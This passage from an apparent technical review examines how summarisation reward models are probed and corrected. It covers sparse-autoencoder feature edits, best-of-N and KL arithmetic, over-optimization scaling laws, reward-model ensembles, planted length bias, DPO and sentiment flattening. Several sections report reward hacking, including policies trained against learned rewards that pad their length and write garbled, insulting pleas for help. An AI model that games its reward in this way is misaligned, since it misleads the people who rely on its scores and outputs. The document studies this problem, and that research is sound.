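At λ = 1, w′ is perpendicular to C, so the score no longer correlates with the feature's activation on those answers. Each attribute has its own λ, chosen so that accuracy on held-out preference pairs falls by at most two percentage points. For a new dataset, the method combines up to four edits based on which attributes most affect the scores, without using data on which answers people preferred.

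The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of five chat reward models. The second column is for models that the researchers fine-tuned on additional pairs instead.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

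The first two tests can't detect an edit that goes too far. Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% on it. The limit on accuracy loss gives some protection, but adding results for pairs where people preferred the longer answer would show much more.

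The researchers also trained two policies on one of the edited reward models. The first policy's answers averaged 285 words, compared with 331 when it was trained on the original reward model, and the second's averaged 291, compared with 318. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated the first policy's answers higher (4.53 out of 10 versus 4.29) and the second's about the same.

### Whether success confirms the name

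Both methods provide evidence against concluding that a "formatting" feature represents formatting just because removing it makes a reward model less sensitive to formatting.

Sun and colleagues looked up GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of features that their method had selected. GPT-4o-mini had described one feature as referring to data structures and functions in programming, but the passages that activated it contained emphasis markers. It had described another as terms about installing software, but the passages that activated that feature contained headings and code blocks. The descriptions named the topics in which such formatting is common. The method could still find these features because it used controlled pairs, not the descriptions.

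Liu and colleagues also tried an autoencoder with no assigned features, then matched each attribute to the feature that correlated with it most. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.55 for assigned features. On one 3-billion-parameter reward model, a single edit based on these weak matches raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs by 9.1 points, while the edit based on assigned features raised it by 4.0. Assigned features did better on average across all five models, so having the right feature does help, but a successful edit on one model is weak evidence that a feature is named correctly.

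A failed edit is just as hard to interpret, because it doesn't show that the feature has the wrong name. When Liu and colleagues kept the assigned features but edited along the decoder's direction d(i) instead of C, the average gain on the hard pairs fell from 6.2 points to 0.5, even though the features tracked their attributes as well as before.

Removing a feature can improve a benchmark result by weakening anything that accompanies the named property. A more direct check would test whether removing the feature closes the score gap between pairs of texts that differ only in that property, and leaves the gap unchanged between pairs that differ in something else.

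### Complete answers that look like good reasoning

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how easily a feature can get a name that overstates what it detects. They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems, ran them through the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the states of one layer. The features therefore come from a language model, not a reward model, and the texts are not summaries.

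The silhouette score measures how cleanly the features separate the two groups. It is near 0 when the groups overlap and 1 when they are completely distinct. The score was 0.005 with all features and 0.79 with only the features that individually separated the groups. The higher score is weak evidence that these are "good reasoning" features, because choosing features that separate two groups and then measuring the separation on the same texts nearly guarantees a high number. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text found almost no separation.

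The groups also differed in ways that have little to do with reasoning. The typical high-reward text had 1,211 words, compared with 453 for the typical low-reward text. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of high-reward texts and 69% of low-reward ones. The researchers scored simple classifiers by how often they would rank a random high-reward text above a random low-reward one, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that used only length, whether there was a box and whether the reasoning section was properly closed scored 0.70. One that used counts of words and phrases scored 0.75 on new texts.

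Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete, but their evidence for this explanation is weaker than they suggest. The 0.70 figure has a margin of ±0.20, and removing the cues for a finished answer hardly affected the word-counting classifier, so other differences in wording must matter too. Still, if counting words can separate the groups, the fact that the features also separate them is not evidence that they track good reasoning.

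The same mistake could occur with summaries. If a policy sometimes hits the 48-token limit mid-sentence, its unfinished summaries will tend to cover less of the post and get lower scores. A feature that responds to a final full stop would then be most active on summaries with good coverage, and a language model asked to describe it might well call it "covers the main points".

### What a study of summaries would need

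No published study appears to apply a sparse autoencoder to a reward model trained on summaries. Huang and colleagues released their reward models with their code, but no suitable autoencoder is available. Sun and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on a base model reconstructed a reward model's states well only in the first ten layers. To use the exact formula, researchers would have to train a new autoencoder on the reward model's final states. TL;DR's training pairs provide at most about 186,000 summaries, far fewer than the 50 million sequences used for SARM, so researchers would need to generate many more. They should also report how much of each score gap lies in the reconstruction error.

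The most useful feature to test would be one that seems to track length. Researchers could compare its activation on a summary, on a padded version with the same facts, and on an equally long version that instead adds a true detail from the post. A length feature should activate more on both longer versions, while a coverage feature should activate more only on the one with the added detail. Researchers could also vary how each version ends, to rule out a feature that only detects finished sentences.

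The labelers' edits from 2020 would then show how the feature affects the score. OpenAI's larger model undervalued edits that shortened a summary but not those that lengthened it. If the new model does the same because it rewards length alone, removing the length feature should bring its choices on shortening edits closer to the labelers' without making it reject many more lengthening edits than the labelers did. If the model instead comes to favor shorter summaries in general, removing the feature has replaced one bias with another, as removing Skywork's features did in Tulu. Rebuilding the states without removing anything, and removing equally active random features, would show how much of any change comes from the procedure itself.

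## What summaries become when a model is trained on the reward

Training a policy on the reward can suggest properties to test, whereas edits, rewrites and dictionary features test properties that a person or a program has already proposed. The policy drifts toward whatever summaries score highly, including kinds that nobody had thought to test, and researchers can read the results. Some of the changes may come from the training method rather than the reward model, so they suggest hypotheses about the reward more than they prove them.

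### Two ways to raise the score

The simpler way involves no training. Best-of-N selection draws N summaries of a post from the starting policy, scores them all and keeps the highest. As N grows, the kept summaries score higher and look less like the starting policy's usual output. The standard measure of that difference is the KL divergence,

KL = E[ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the new policy writes summary y of post x, π₀(y|x) is the starting policy's probability of writing it, and E is the average over the new policy's summaries. It is zero when the two policies are identical.

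For best-of-N selection, we can calculate it. Let u be the share of the starting policy's summaries that score below a given one. That summary wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. Selection therefore multiplies the summary's probability by N · u^(N−1). Among winners, log u averages −1/N, so

KL = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

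For N = 64, this gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A typical winner is about 24 times as likely as before, and no summary can become more than 64 times as likely. The formula assumes that no two draws tie. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives it as an upper bound.

Best-of-N selection can select only the kinds of summary that the starting policy already writes occasionally. A kind that the policy writes once in 100 tries has a 47% chance of appearing among 64 draws, while one that it writes once in a million tries will almost never appear.

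Reinforcement learning can go much further. The policy writes summaries, receives scores, and changes its weights to make high-scoring summaries more likely, and each round builds on the last. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which in their case was the model that imitates reference summaries:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

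On average the penalty equals β times the KL divergence. The policy that maximizes this reward has a known form, which Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use as their starting point:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) makes the probabilities for each post add up to 1, and it absorbs the constant that training on pairs leaves undetermined.

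The formula shows how training can magnify a slight preference. Suppose one summary scores 0.1 points higher than another, which means a labeler would pick it about 52% of the time. With β = 0.05, the value in OpenAI's main runs, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of writing the higher-scoring summary rather than the other by e², or about 7.4. With β = 0.35, which OpenAI used in an early run, the factor is only 1.3. Real training moves toward the ideal policy but doesn't reach it.

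### What improved first

OpenAI's main policies, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, ended 18 and 14 nats from their starting points, respectively. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation policy ten times its size. On the 7-point scales, the trained policies beat the imitation policies on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, most clearly on coverage. Labelers gave the top overall mark to 45% of the larger trained policy's summaries, 20% of the imitation policy's and 23% of the references.

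We would expect a gain in coverage if the reward model rewards coverage, but the trained policies also wrote longer summaries, close to the length limit. So Stiennon and colleagues used their logistic regression to predict win rates at equal length. For instance, with an invented length coefficient of 1.5, a policy whose summaries are 20% longer than its rival's and win 70% of comparisons would win 64% at equal length. By this method, length explained about a third of the gap between the larger trained policy and the imitation policy of the same size.

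The ratings of news summaries give a rough estimate of how much length contributed to the trained policy's advantage. The larger trained policy averaged 175 characters and an overall rating of 5.25, while the imitation policy averaged 127 characters and 4.41. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.38 points higher for the imitation policy and 0.87 points higher for the trained one. At those rates, the 48-character difference would account for 0.18 to 0.42 points of the 0.84-point gap, or about a fifth to a half. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the trained policy at every length.

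So training did more than make the policy's summaries longer. It is still unclear how much of the extra length came from a reward for length, since a reward model that rewarded only coverage would also push a policy toward the length limit.

Copying changed little. The share of word pairs that match the post in order rose from 49.0% to 53.3% at the smaller size and fell from 48.9% to 46.0% at the larger size. Neither policy became a sentence copier like the one from the 2019 project.

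### What strong optimization produced

Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies on an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with different values of β. Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then 0.05 raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 and then 19.0 nats, and other runs went much further. Labelers compared the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization, the labelers' preference fell increasingly short of what the reward model predicted. Eventually the two were anti-correlated across policies, so that a policy with a higher score produced worse summaries. This doesn't mean that the reward model would rank two ordinary summaries backwards.

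The paper prints eight summaries from a policy about 250 nats from its starting point. In the one about a broken fridge, the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" despite a reasonable compromise offer, with negative effects on the lease "both financially and relationally thoght wise". The writer calls the landlord's behavior "dumbass" and ends with "please pls halp". All eight summaries contain three question marks in a row, the misspelling "thoght", the word "dumbass" and the word "pls". Six mention a compromise, although none of the reference summaries does and the posts cover subjects as different as old scars and a password left on a work computer. The researchers point out that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

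Some of this agrees with the results from the edited summaries. OpenAI's final reward model was the same size as the earlier one, and its training data included all the earlier model's labels. It often scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added, even on a forum where people don't ask for advice. The over-optimized policy ended every summary with a plea for help, which fits that preference. It also wrote long summaries, which a reward for length would encourage.

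A reader can only guess from the samples whether the reward model rewards the other quirks. Reinforcement learning makes a whole summary more likely when it scores well, so a harmless oddity can spread along with the phrase that raised the score. The reward model may give summaries a higher score for "thoght wise", or the policy may have picked up the misspelling by accident and the penalty may have been too weak to remove it. To find out, a researcher could delete one quirk at a time and rescore the summaries.

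Over-optimization also happens with metrics that aren't learned, such as ROUGE. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N selection with up to 2,048 draws, quality peaked sooner when they selected for ROUGE than when they selected for the reward model's score, and the peak was much lower. They also found that at the same average reward, best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting policy. The same KL divergence from that policy, say 10 nats, can therefore mean quite different amounts of optimization under the two methods.

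### How quality rises and falls

Measuring the decline precisely would take many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score. The prompts were general instructions and did not come from a summary dataset.

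With d = √KL, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the gold score followed

best-of-N: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty). Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-N peak at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at d = α/β, which is four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at e², or about 7.4 times, the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N curve with up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

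Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus random error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for higher scores then raises quality by half as much as the score, on average, however hard one selects. Gao and colleagues prove this and conclude that such errors can't explain the fall in their gold scores. Either the errors are less regular than this, or the small reward models rewarded something that lowers the gold score. Ordinary random error is therefore enough to explain a policy that improves less than its score suggests, but a policy that gets worse as its score rises is evidence of a specific fault in the reward model.

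Larger reward models and more data both raised the gold score that a policy could reach. A larger policy gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

More recently, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) related performance to the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds about log M, a larger budget no longer helps without more comparisons, and doubling the comparisons adds only 0.69 to log M. The study's gold model had 70 billion parameters.

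A gold model can't reveal a fault that it shares with the models trained on its labels. If both reward length, the gold score will keep rising as summaries fill with padding. These curves also don't show which properties of the summaries change during training.

### Changes shared by several reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues measured those properties, mostly on summaries. At each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. On held-out TL;DR pairs, the 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best of 16 summaries more than half the time. Training a policy on one reward model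 made the reward models agree less about the policy's new summaries.

Averaging several reward models should cancel errors found in only one of them. For this to work, Eisenstein and colleagues had to fix the constant for each post, which they did by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. In best-of-N selection on TL;DR, summaries chosen by the average of five models with different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy's in 90% of comparisons, compared with 85.3% for single models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of their faults. When the researchers used a separate language model as judge, they saw more over-optimization from reinforcement learning.

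TL;DR summaries were still twice as long in characters after reinforcement learning on the averaged reward, and policies trained on the individual reward models also wrote much longer ones. In the preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Because all five reward models led to longer summaries, the cause must be something they share, such as the preference pairs or the design, rather than an accident in one network. The small length difference in the pairs is consistent with training magnifying slight preferences. The longer summaries could still have scored well because they covered more of the source text.

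Eisenstein and colleagues also report that copying doubled, but their measure makes this doubtful. They counted the characters in the longest sequence that a summary shares with its post, in order but with gaps allowed, and did not divide by the summary's length. A longer summary will score higher on this measure even if it copies the same proportion of its text. Summary length also doubled, so the proportion copied may have stayed about the same.

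Rewarding factual consistency had the opposite effect. On XSum, a dataset of news articles with very short summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models trained to predict whether one text follows from another, not which summaries people prefer. The policies' summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. This is a sensible way to avoid errors. If each statement independently has a 90% chance of being right, a summary with one statement is error-free 90% of the time, and a summary with four only 66% of the time. The reward models may have measured accuracy well, but the reward left out coverage, which readers also want.

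Something similar happened in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a policy summarized data about a user and earned reward when another model could predict the user's behavior with high probability. The summaries came to consist largely of the user's activities and used little from the other sources. Again the reward was not a model of human preference, and the summaries lost information that did little to raise the reward.

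Training on a narrow reward doesn't always visibly harm the summaries. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that two of the researchers read 200 summaries from policies trained with a topic-matching reward and found none that repeated topic words excessively. The training also penalized length. With no cases in 200, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, but the researchers were checking only for this fault.

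### A length bias planted on purpose

In all these experiments, nobody knew beforehand how much the preference data favored length for its own sake, but Fisch and colleagues controlled this. They trained an "oracle" reward model on TL;DR, used it to relabel all the pairs, and treated its scores as the truth. Where one summary had at least 10% more tokens, the oracle scored the longer one higher 61% of the time. They then chose seven training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was labeled better between 20% and 80% of the time.

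Every label in these sets is correct by the oracle's standard. The bias comes entirely from which pairs the researchers kept, so a model trained on the 80% set could still learn to use length as a stand-in for quality. Relabeling the same pairs more carefully would not prevent this.

The policies in this experiment did not learn by reinforcement. One standard method they tested, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Solving the formula for the ideal policy for the reward gives

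r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The last term cancels between two summaries of one post, so the policy can serve as its own reward model and be trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Fisch and colleagues compared this method with first training a separate reward model on the biased pairs and then training the policy to match its score differences. In a more cautious version, the policy had to score well under the least favorable of several reward models. They trained one such group of five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. If one model rewards length and another penalizes it, the policy gains nothing from length alone.

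All the methods scored about equally well with the oracle when trained on unbiased pairs. When they were trained on the same pairs with a planted bias, the policies that learned from separate reward models scored significantly higher than those trained directly, especially in the cautious version. A lower oracle score doesn't by itself show that a policy wrote summaries of the wrong length. Showing that would require comparing summary lengths across the seven training sets.

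Controlling for length during training may not prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that policies trained directly on preference pairs also over-optimize, and that their win rates follow the curve Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Adding a length correction to the objective did not stop win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse. Smaller models relied more on length.

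### Flatter summaries, and what to blame

A policy's summaries can also lose emotion. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on TL;DR and CNN/Daily Mail texts with a clear positive or negative tone. They ran a sentiment classifier on the summaries and measured how much its scores varied. Low variance means most summaries sound about equally neutral.

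| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Loss of variance | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 0.210 | – | 35.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.05 | 0.184 | 12% | 36.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.10 | 0.121 | 42% | 36.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.20 | 0.073 | 65% | 37.1 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | 20% | 36.1 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | 28% | 36.4 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | 33% | 36.7 |

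The paper reports that reinforcement learning reduces variance by 30–40%, but its figures range from 12% to 65%. In a small test with 50 pairs, three people also found the trained policy's summaries more neutral than the imitation model's, so the reduction is probably real.

Krasitskii and colleagues split each part of the training objective into a share that favors emotional words and a share that suppresses them. The shares are 18% and 82% for the KL penalty, 42% and 58% for the reward, and 25% and 75% for clipping (a limit on how far one update can change the policy). Each pair adds up to 100%, so the 82% is a share of the penalty's own attribution. It therefore doesn't support their claim that the penalty "accounts for" about 82% of the negative attribution on emotional words, which is why they mainly blame the penalty rather than the reward model.

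The penalty's share of the suppression depends on each part's total attribution. If the reward has 10 units of total attribution and the other two parts have 1 unit each, the penalty causes 0.82 of the 7.37 units of suppression, or 11%. If the penalty has the 10 units instead, its share is 86%.

The effect of β is even harder to reconcile with the explanation. A larger β pulls the policy more strongly toward the imitation model, whose sentiment variance is 0.210, but in the table the variance moves further from 0.210 as β grows, and ROUGE-L moves further from 35.8. The penalty alone does not push the policy to become flatter than its starting point. Krasitskii and colleagues suggest that it suppresses rare words, including emotional ones, but a policy that used those words exactly as often as the imitation model would incur no penalty.

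The reward model may be responsible after all. With a very large β, the variance must return to 0.210. As β falls to 0.20, the policy might start writing neutral summaries because they score slightly higher. By β = 0.05, stronger optimization might have led it to emotional summaries that score higher still, as happened when OpenAI's over-optimized policy produced insults and pleas. Training with β at 1 or 5 would test this, since the variance should then rise toward 0.210.

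The runs may also not have followed the stated objective. For example, a sign error in the code would push the policy away from the imitation model, and push harder as β grew. Measuring each policy's KL divergence from the imitation model would quickly settle this. The ordering could also be due to chance, since the table has no error margins, but chance would have to produce the same ordering under both training methods.

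As a remedy, the researchers weakened the penalty on emotional words by 30%, which raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158. Judging by the table, a smaller β should raise the variance whatever causes the flattening, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers acknowledge that the reward model may contribute to the flattening.

DPO gives another reason not to infer a reward model's preferences directly from a policy. Its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts, so it can fall while both become less likely. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case, some policies that minimize the loss almost never write the preferred texts and put nearly all their probability on text that appears in no training pair. Labelers did not choose that text, and no separate reward model scored it highly.

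Best-of-N selection would be a cleaner test of whether the reward model favors neutral summaries, because it involves no weight updates, penalty or clipping. Researchers could draw 64 summaries of each post from the imitation model, keep the highest-scoring one, and compare its sentiment with that of a random draw. If the selected summaries were consistently more neutral, the reward model's scores would have to be the reason, though those summaries might have scored higher because they were also more accurate or complete. Researchers could check this by changing only the tone of the selected summaries and scoring them again. If the selected summaries were no more neutral, the trained model's neutral tone would come from the training method, or from kinds of summary that the imitation model almost never writes.
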